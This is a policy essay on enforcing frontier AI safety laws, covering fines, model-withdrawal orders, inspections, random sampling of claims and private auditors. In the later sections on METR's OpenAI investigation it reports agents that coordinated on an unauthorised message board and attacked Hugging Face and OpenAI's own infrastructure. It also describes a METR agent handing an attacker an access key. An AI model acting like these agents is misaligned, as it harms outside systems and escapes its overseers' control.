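Damage to a developer's reputation adds to whatever penalty the law imposes, so the fine can be smaller. If a violation would also cost a developer $400 million in lost contracts when it became public, the fine in the first example could fall from $500 million to $100 million. How much to rely on this depends on who would be harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British companies penalised for financial misconduct. The companies' reputational losses were nearly nine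 times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had harmed third parties. Reputational losses would therefore punish an AI developer for leaking customers' data without much help from the state, but probably not for increasing the risk that a stranger uses its model to make a weapon.

Penalising companies that complied, or tried to, weakens deterrence, because a penalty deters by making violation more expensive than compliance. If the regulator penalises 20% of violators but also mistakenly penalises 5% of compliant companies, breaking the rule raises the risk of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, and the necessary penalty rises to $667 million. The unclear wording of AI rules makes such mistakes more likely. Legislators have responded by excusing some errors. The EU can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and California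 exempts misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Both exceptions protect careful companies, but careless ones can also try to use them as a defence in court.

Finally, many companies follow rules because their managers think they should, whatever the odds of getting caught. For these companies the formula overstates the penalty needed, and a small fine can even reduce compliance. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they felt they were now buying a service, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Companies may not respond as parents do, so this experiment shouldn't decide AI policy. But a $1 million penalty could easily look like a price to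 a company with $70 billion in revenue, and managers who opposed a risky release might find it harder to win the argument once a colleague had worked out what it would cost in fines.

### Starting with persuasion

A regulator usually can't tell at first whether a company that broke a rule was calculating, confused or careless. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that the regulator begin by assuming good faith and trying persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator issues a warning, then a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the base and very few to reach the top.

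The pyramid depends on having severe penalties at the top. Companies listen to a polite request because they know harsher penalties could follow, so a regulator that can threaten only small fines has little to escalate to. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic also has a weak threat, because companies know it will rarely dare to use it.

Some evidence supports starting gently. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) studied inspections of Australian nursing homes. Compliance improved after visits by inspectors who made their disapproval clear while treating managers with respect, but not after visits by inspectors who were hostile or merely tolerant. However, the study was about inspectors' manner and didn't test whether escalating penalties works. The reviews of corporate crime by Simpson and colleagues are more relevant. They found that combinations of measures deterred companies better than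 punishment alone, but few of the studies they covered tested a planned sequence.

Other evidence is less favourable. Shimshack and Ward found that inspections improved compliance at other plants only when they resulted in a fine, which counts against settling most cases quietly. Short and Toffel's finding on commitments made under threat counts against relying on threats to get promises. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors stayed near the bottom of their enforcement pyramid until the bank failed.

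The formula shows another weakness of always starting with persuasion, which is that the first violation carries no penalty. This matters little when a developer has filed a vague report and can rewrite it, but a developer that skipped a test and released the model has already collected its $100 million and exposed the public to the risk. A regulator should therefore use persuasion for failures that a company can correct before they do harm, and go straight to a penalty for deliberate or irreversible violations.

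The EU has most of the steps that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then request changes and fine a company that doesn't make them. Its most severe step is to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. SB 53 has only one step, a lawsuit for up to $1 million. New York's officials may have more options. PYMNTS expects the new office in the Department of Financial Services to follow that department's habit of detailed reviews, which could end in consent orders (agreements in which a company accepts legally binding changes to its operations).

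### Orders to withdraw a model

The more a model earns, the more an order to withdraw it costs the developer, so a legislature does not have to guess the right amount. If one model brought in 30% of a developer's $70 billion annual revenue, it would earn about $58 million a day, and nine days offline would cost more in lost revenue than the $500 million fine. Unlike a fine, the order also reduces the danger directly, and it can work within hours, as it did with Fable 5.

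Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't work for every model or every danger. A developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Withdrawal also doesn't stop agents that the developer runs inside the company, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. For those cases, the regulator would need the power to stop a test or a training run. Withdrawal would also harm hospitals, banks and other customers who depend on the model and did nothing wrong.

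Withdrawing a model entirely is so disruptive that officials may put it off too long, as the FAA did with grounding the 737 MAX. They are more likely to act if they can first order a smaller restriction, such as disabling one capability, limiting the model to vetted users or stopping sales to new customers.

An order also needs a penalty for defying it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model causes catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Defiance would almost certainly be detected, because anyone can see whether a public model is running. But $20 million is only about a third of what the model in the example earns each day. Unless running costs took up most of that income, a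 company that weighed only money would pay the fine and leave the model on. The daily fine should exceed the model's daily revenue, which a legislature could ensure by setting the fine as a percentage of that revenue.

Companies will want a judge to be able to review an order that could cost them so much. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting developers go to federal court to challenge decisions to block their models. The same proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, and President Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Court review is a reasonable protection if the order stays in force until the judge rules. Otherwise, the developer could release the model months before the ruling.

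### Liability of executives

Shareholders pay a company's fine, but executives decide when to release a model, and they may have bonuses or shares that depend on the release date. Penalties on individuals are meant to give executives a personal reason to comply. The best-known American example is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts and allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for those who wilfully certify false ones.

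New York may copy part of this. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Certification makes it harder for that officer to claim ignorance and gives employees who know of a false statement a specific person to warn.

There is little evidence that penalising individuals works. Simpson and colleagues found no significant effect of punitive sanctions on individuals when regulators used them alone. It is also hard to prove what one person in a large organisation knew, and a company may have someone with little power sign. If the head of safety signs while the chief executive sets the release date, the law will mostly discourage good people from becoming head of safety. The duty should fall on whoever has the authority to stop the release. Criminal penalties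 are easiest to justify for lying to the regulator, because intent is clearer there than in a misjudged safety decision.

### Penalties and hidden incidents

The strongest practical objection to heavy penalties is that they give companies a reason to hide what went wrong. Regulators learn about most AI incidents from the developers, so less honest reporting would be a serious loss.

In the first example, a developer has broken the rule, and the violation has led to an incident that only its own staff have seen. If it reports the incident, it pays $500 million. If it says nothing, the regulator has perhaps one chance in twenty of finding out, so the expected penalty is $25 million. Raising the fine increases both figures, but the developer should still expect to pay 20 times as much if it reports the incident.

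In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging a company that reports itself about as much as it would have expected to pay by staying silent. With a $500 million penalty and a one-in-five chance of detection, that would be $100 million. The company then has no reason to hide a violation, and because the reduced penalty still equals its gain from the violation, it has no reason to commit one.

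This works only if hiding a violation doesn't lower the chance of detection. If hiding lowers that chance to one in twenty, the regulator would have to cut the penalty for a reported violation to $25 million so that reporting costs no more than hiding, and the developer would keep $75 million of its gain. A separate penalty for concealment prevents this. For hiding to cost as much on average as a $100 million penalty for a reported violation, the total penalty for a concealed violation has to be $100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion, of which $1.5 billion is for the concealment.

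The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, even if it broke no other rule. That is the right order of magnitude. In California, failing to report an incident carries the same $1 million maximum as the violation that led to it, so a company risks little more by concealing the incident.

Employees can raise the chance of detection by reporting violations, which reduces the penalty needed. SB 53 lets staff who work on serious safety risks sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting, although legislators removed its protection for contractors. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, according to Morrison Foerster. Individuals can also face prosecution for a cover-up. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, for concealing a data breach from federal investigators.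 The court sentenced him to probation, but the case gave other security chiefs good reason to report breaches.

Aviation has long treated self-reported violations more leniently. American pilots who send a confidential report within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own environmental violations went on to improve their compliance, although companies that volunteer such reports may be more careful to begin with.

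None of this helps if a developer doesn't know what its agents have done. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, and California's 15 days run from discovery. A company that monitors its agents badly may never trigger either deadline, and it would pay less than a company that looked carefully and reported what it found. Legislators should therefore require adequate monitoring separately from reporting. The penalty for failing to monitor should be larger than the amount the company saved, divided by the chance that an inspector notices the failure.

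## What to inspect, and how often

The penalty a regulator needs depends on its chance of catching a violation. That chance depends on which developers its inspectors examine, which records they read and when they ask for them.

### Which developers

Most laws identify frontier developers by the computing power they use to train a model. Fixed thresholds cover more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that about 30 public models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Above California's threshold of 10²⁶, they expected the number to rise from 2 to between 45 and 148. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would give inspectors a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning expected about 14 to 16 new models a year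 to fall within a factor of ten of that run.

A training threshold also misses some capable models. Many models do better on hard problems when they use more computing power to answer (inference compute). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more inference compute.

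*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that a developer has trained to benefit from heavy inference. It also notes that many of these techniques stop helping after a point, so a small company can't turn just any model into a frontier one by running it longer.

Even training compute can be counted in different ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. A company near the threshold will prefer whichever definition keeps it below, so the regulator needs to settle the definition and then check the company's figures. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises lists compute use among the declarations that the EU should learn to verify.

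Legislators raised California's revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in progress, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A revenue threshold misses a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell yet. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, so the legislature must now update the definition when it goes out of date.

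Ball and Ramakrishnan would look at a company's spending instead, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would cover a laboratory with no product, and a company's spending changes more slowly than its models do. But a spending threshold would miss a company that cheaply modified someone else's powerful model.

A capability threshold tracks the actual danger most closely, but a developer can't know what a model can do before at least partly training and testing it. If finding a dangerous ability brought the developer under regulation, it would have a reason not to look for one.

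It is probably best to inspect any developer that reaches a set level of spending or training compute, whichever comes first, and to decide how closely to inspect it based on the capability of its models. Inspectors should treat a covered developer's newest model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, so that testing can only reduce the developer's burden. The inspectorate would also need the power to add a smaller developer by name if its model turned out to be unusually capable.

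### Which activities

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should examine a company as a whole, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Some risks don't come from a particular model. For example, a thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor agents. The table lists six activities an inspector could examine.

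| Activity | What an inspector asks to see | What non-compliance looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety claims | The test behind each claim, its date and the version of the model | The developer never ran the test, ran it on an older version or ran it after release |
| Raw evaluation results | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and the settings | The published report leaves out the worst runs |
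| Security of model weights | A list of who can copy the weights, the access log and the results of attempted break-ins | Former employees still have access, or copies exist that appear in no log |
| Training runs | A register of large runs, with the compute used, the approvals and the tests due at each stage | A run is missing from the register, or training continued past a test that nobody did |
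| Models used only inside the company | A list of these models and agents, their permissions, the date staff began using them and the monitoring alerts | Staff used a model for weeks before anyone tested it, or agents have permissions that nobody approved |
| Incident logs | The whole log, including near misses, and the system records behind it | Entries are late or missing, or the log is empty because the company barely monitors its agents |

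To check a published claim, an inspector first has to turn it into specific yes-or-no questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) shows how. Suppose a developer promises that its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to use, will stay accurate after release. A reviewer can ask whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, whether it reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether it holds a meeting after each release. If a promise is too vague to turn into such questions, the inspector should publish a finding that nobody can tell whether the company has kept it.

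Companies can make some kinds of evidence look good much more easily than others. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to hand over and reveal few secrets, but they only show what a company intends. Approval emails show whether it follows its procedures. Staff interviews and system logs come closer to showing what people actually do. After reading a policy, an inspector should therefore pick one real case, such as an employee's request for access to model weights, and follow it through the logs from start to finish.

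Raw evaluation results can mislead even if nobody falsified them. Since many models perform better with more inference compute, a developer can make a model look less dangerous by testing it with very little. Inspectors should compare the test settings with what customers can buy, and repeat a few tests themselves.

Inspectors can check how well a company protects its model weights without seeing them, but they will still learn where the defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a flaw during a security review and later used it to break into the storage of the bank Capital One. Inspectors should read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, and the company should be able to log what they open.

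Inspectors also need to know who was responsible for each decision. The EU's code of practice asks developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and giving assurance that this work is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this. An inspector could interview the people assigned these responsibilities one at a time and ask each who could have stopped the last release.

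#### Which risks to put first

People in Europe disagree about which risks the AI Office should concentrate on. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warns against the Office spending all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. She thinks headlines shouldn't determine what the Office inspects. In November the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected her one of its two chairs.

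Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that she suggested it could start with cyber risks. Touzet added that regulators shouldn't ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

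Touzet is mostly concerned with which companies to inspect and Lázaro Cabrera with which risks, so the Office could largely satisfy both by examining a few developers across the full range of risks. It would still have to divide its time, and OSHA's record suggests giving priority to places where inspections would change the most, which may not be where the last accident happened. When an agent breaks into another company's network, the victim may notice, and the developer has commercial reasons to prevent a repeat. Outsiders are much less likely to notice that a model has been manipulating its users or has weak safeguards against helping someone make a weapon, so inspecting for these problems adds more than news coverage suggests.

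There is still a case for spending a lot of time on loss of control, because the possible damage is so large and developers have had such trouble preventing escapes. At the start of each year, the Office could publish how it will divide its checks between risks, and reserve some checks to assign at random across all the risks. Bad news in a given week would then have less influence on what it inspects.

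### When to inspect

An inspector has the most influence before a release, because the developer is keen to proceed and no customers depend on the model yet. A US executive order of 2 June is a small step toward pre-release inspection. Developers are to give the federal government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*. Under the order's terms, this isn't a permit requirement.

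Employees often behave better when they expect a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues point out that this is an advantage of inspecting before a release, when careful work matters most. But companies will resist any delay to a release, and problems can build up unseen if releases are far apart. A check before release also comes too late for a model that the company's own staff and agents already use, so the inspectorate should do its first check before internal use begins.

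Annual reviews are standard in many industries, and Homewood and colleagues suggest one every 12 months even in their most thorough option. For a developer that releases four models a year, much of an annual review could be out of date within three months. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, and automated monitoring for things that change daily. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when they change.

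After a serious incident, inspectors need to act within days, and they should first order the company to preserve its logs. They may also hear of problems from insiders or customers. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Its general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the main duties of model developers, so a member of the public who suspects such a violation has no obvious way to report it to the Office.

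Unannounced checks are the best way to see ordinary practice, and they don't require a visit. The inspectorate could pick a past date at random and give the developer 24 hours to hand over that day's access log for the model weights. The developer couldn't change how it had behaved that day and would have little time to alter the log. The law would have to make developers keep these logs, perhaps for a year.

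A reasonable programme for each developer would be a full review of its management every year, a check of each major model before internal use and again before release, and a random request for logs every month. If an inspectorate stationed staff permanently at the company, as the NRC does at nuclear plants, they could do much of this as part of their daily work.

### Why some checks should be random

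Inspectors should use their judgement to choose most checks, because some claims matter far more than others. But a developer that learns how they choose can be careful where they usually look and careless elsewhere, so they should choose the rest by lottery, which means any claim might be checked. Inspectors can also use the random checks to estimate how common violations are, which they can't do with targeted checks because those focus on where violations are likely. Homewood and colleagues recommend testing a random set of controls for each of a company's objectives. The inspectorate should draw the lots only after the developer has published its claims.

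Suppose there are 8 developers, each releases 4 models a year, and each release comes with 10 claims that an inspector can check. That makes 320 claims a year. If the inspectorate checks a random quarter of them, or 80, a developer that has made three false claims escapes only if all three fall outside the sample:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

Inspectors have a 58% chance of catching a developer with three false claims on at least one of them. The chance is 25% for a developer with one false claim and about 95% for one with ten. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false claim they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching the developer with three false claims falls to 33%.

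The same checks give an estimate of how many claims are false. If 12 of the 80 are false, or 15%, the 95% confidence interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.08

or roughly 7% to 23%. That is precise enough to show that false claims are a real problem, but the inspectorate couldn't tell whether a fall to 10% the following year was more than luck.

The interval should be wider if the inspectorate wants to know how reliable developers' claims are in general, and not just how many of this year's 320 were false. False claims cluster by company, since one careless team may make several. If 10 of the 12 false claims came from a single developer, the other seven developers would have a rate of only about 3%. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of checks per developer and ρ measures how similar claims from the same developer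 are. With 10 checks per developer and a ρ of 0.2, the interval widens to about 2% to 28%.

The inspectorate can combine random checks with targeted ones. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, according to National Law Review. If 40 of the 320 claims concerned such risks, inspectors could check all 40 and a random 40 of the remaining 280. The chance of catching a developer with three false claims on other subjects would then fall from 58% to 37%. To estimate the overall rate of false claims, inspectors would have to count each randomly checked claim seven times, because they checked only one in seven of the remaining claims.

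### Finding out whether inspection works

Random timing can show whether inspections change what developers do. For each developer, the inspectorate could pick two months of the year at random in which to check access to the weights, and randomly choose which of these checks to announce two weeks ahead. At the end of the year, it would collect the access logs for all twelve months and calculate the share of requests that a second person had approved, as the company's policy requires.

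If approvals rise before an announced check and then fall back, employees are behaving well only for the inspector. If approvals rise after a check and stay high, the check probably changed how employees work. If nothing changes, either the checks achieve nothing or the possibility of being checked had already improved conduct.

To separate those last two explanations, the inspectorate could randomize when it starts checking each activity at each developer. With 8 developers and the six activities in the table, there are 48 combinations. It could pick 24 at random to start in January, leave the other 24 until July, and tell each developer which activities come first. At the end of June it would take ten records from every combination and compare the two groups. Inspectors should leave the most dangerous activities out of the draw and check them from the start.

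If the records were independent, this test would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 20% to 10%. With the same clustering as before, the chance would be less than half, so the inspectorate might need to repeat the test for several years. The test would also underestimate the effect of inspection if developers improved on every subject as soon as inspectors began checking a few.

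The inspectorate should test its inspectors too, as the state auditors tested New York City's reviewers of hiring software. Suppose two teams examine the same release separately. The first finds 12 violations and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it notices about 60% of violations and that the total is about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The real number is probably higher, because some violations are hard for any team to spot.

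Other signs of failure are visible without an experiment:

- Policies and forms are complete, but the system logs look the same as they did before inspections began.
- Many of a company's documents date from the fortnight before a visit.
- Developers make fewer or vaguer claims. If the average falls from ten checkable claims per release to six, a drop in false claims may not be good news.
- Employees give inspectors identical answers, or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.
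- Inspectors keep finding faults that the developer said it had fixed.
- The inspectorate learns about serious incidents from the news.

None of these signs would reveal that a framework requires too little of the developer, and outside reviewers may not be allowed to check for this. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic's framework limits its regular third-party reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". After each serious incident, the inspectorate should therefore ask whether following all the rules would have prevented it. If the answer is usually yes, the inspectorate needs to enforce the rules better, and if it is usually no, the legislature needs to change them.

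## Using private auditors

An inspectorate could leave some of this checking to private auditors, non-government bodies that check whether a company complies with the rules. They can often pay specialists more than a civil service can, and if developers pay the auditors, taxpayers don't have to. But an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please that developer. An experiment in Gujarat measured how much this distorts auditors' reports, and found that different arrangements could remove most of the distortion.

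### The Gujarat auditor experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict, since an audit firm may audit a plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator can disqualify auditors that file inaccurate reports.

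In practice, the system produced little reliable information. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200–300. This was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

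The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private audit firms. Half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

1. The system assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
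3. A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the agency would repeat.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged against the agency's.

The agency also repeated readings at a random sample of plants under the old system, where 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The share of false readings was 23 percentage points (about 80%) lower under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

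Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the other Gujarat experiment, doubling the number of inspections had little effect on pollution. Better information about the worst plants seems to have reduced pollution more than extra visits to ordinary ones did.

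Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. An example shows why the changes may reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of five clients, and one client will drop it if it reports a failing. If it reports honestly, it will make $8 million next year. If it hides the failing, and the regulator repeats one check in five and strikes off auditors that it catches, its expected profit is

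0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $0 = $8 million

The auditor gains nothing on average by being honest, even though the regulator repeats a fifth of the auditor's checks. If the regulator assigns the auditors, the client can't drop this auditor, who then earns the full $10 million by being honest, and even a small chance of getting caught makes lying unprofitable.

### Inspecting the auditors of American companies

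The United States took a different approach to financial auditing after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to have to change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress didn't require it.

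Each year the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of each firm's audits, mostly by risk and partly at random, and read the working papers to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes the failings it finds in those audits, but it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

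The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, brokers and dealers. Listed companies with a higher market value pay more. Its budget for 2025 was about $400 million. The auditors it inspects contribute little, so it doesn't depend on them the way they depend on their clients.

Most studies find that audits improved after the 2002 law. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that barred PCAOB inspections. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and warned more often that a client might not survive. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the inspections covered a company's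 auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the law, and that they had generally done worse work than those that stayed.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The researchers did not use random assignment, and they judged audits by indirect signs because nobody had checked the companies' accounts a second time. Many audits also remained poor despite inspection. In 2023, two decades after the PCAOB's creation, its inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. The share across all audits is probably lower, since inspectors look for risky ones.

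Inspectors also have to keep secret which audits they will check. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm revised some of its work before the inspectors came. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for staff cheating on training exams.

### The audit laws in Illinois and California

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on what the auditor finds. The auditor must have access to experts on the safety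 of frontier models.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework and met its publication duties, and assesses its internal controls. It can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and to send that version to the state.

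Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act again allows redactions. A developer could withhold the passages an inspector most needs, although it must explain in general terms what it removed and why. The developer can also stop the auditor from taking notes or keeping copies. This protects secrets, but it could leave the auditor with no working papers to inspect later, and the PCAOB's method depends on them.

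California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026 but doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must consider an applicant's competence, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also have procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its findings or has poor cybersecurity. The companies may pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

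A California State Senate press release calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. An earlier version gave developers a strong reason to take part, because certification would have been a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Legislators weakened and then removed this defence. A court can now treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an audit, but also less reason to look for the most lenient auditor. Legislators also dropped a state commission, described in a California State Assembly analysis, that would have written the standards for audits.

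The second law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans unregistered auditors from checking whether companies' AI controls comply with state law, starting in January 2029. A registered auditor can't evaluate its own earlier work, must keep its evidence for ten years, and must say in its report what it was unable to see. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. But the auditor gives its report only to the company, and the law doesn't require either to send it to the state. An early version of the law barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit.

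### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

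The best argument for private auditors is that three invited researchers saw far more than California did, if the state's complaint is right, even though the state had subpoena powers. The researchers also got better evidence by asking for it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records that it had selected, then supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, after they pointed out that the first set was incomplete.

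OpenAI controlled the investigation in other ways. It set the dates the researchers could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers also didn't assess how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to change. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes.

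METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $67,000 for each day at the company. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the investigators used a model from the same family as those in the attack. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues relied on it because there was too much material for three people to read. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An auditor with its own budget could have repeated part of the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed it to use the records that way.

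The credits probably influenced METR less than its need for future access did. It couldn't spend them on salaries, but it can't do this kind of work unless companies invite it in. An auditor that refuses all payment can therefore still have a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered METR's relationships with companies and whether a harsh report would discourage others from inviting investigators. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

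Private auditors can also have security problems. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had obtained one of its access keys by asking a METR agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. The attacker used them only on publicly available models, but a similar breach could do much more harm at an auditor with access to unreleased models or lists of security flaws.

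METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggests that the law should force companies to accept investigations of severe incidents if they won't grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes.

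### How the AI rules compare with Gujarat's

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois, from 2028 | California, from 2028–29 | METR at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | The developer | The developer | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer | The developer, at market rates | No fee; OpenAI gave credits |
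| Does anyone routinely repeat the auditor's checks? | Yes, 20% of readings | No | No; the state can investigate complaints | No |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | Yes, in the second year | No | No | No |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The developer; the state and public get a redacted version | The company | OpenAI; the public got a redacted version |

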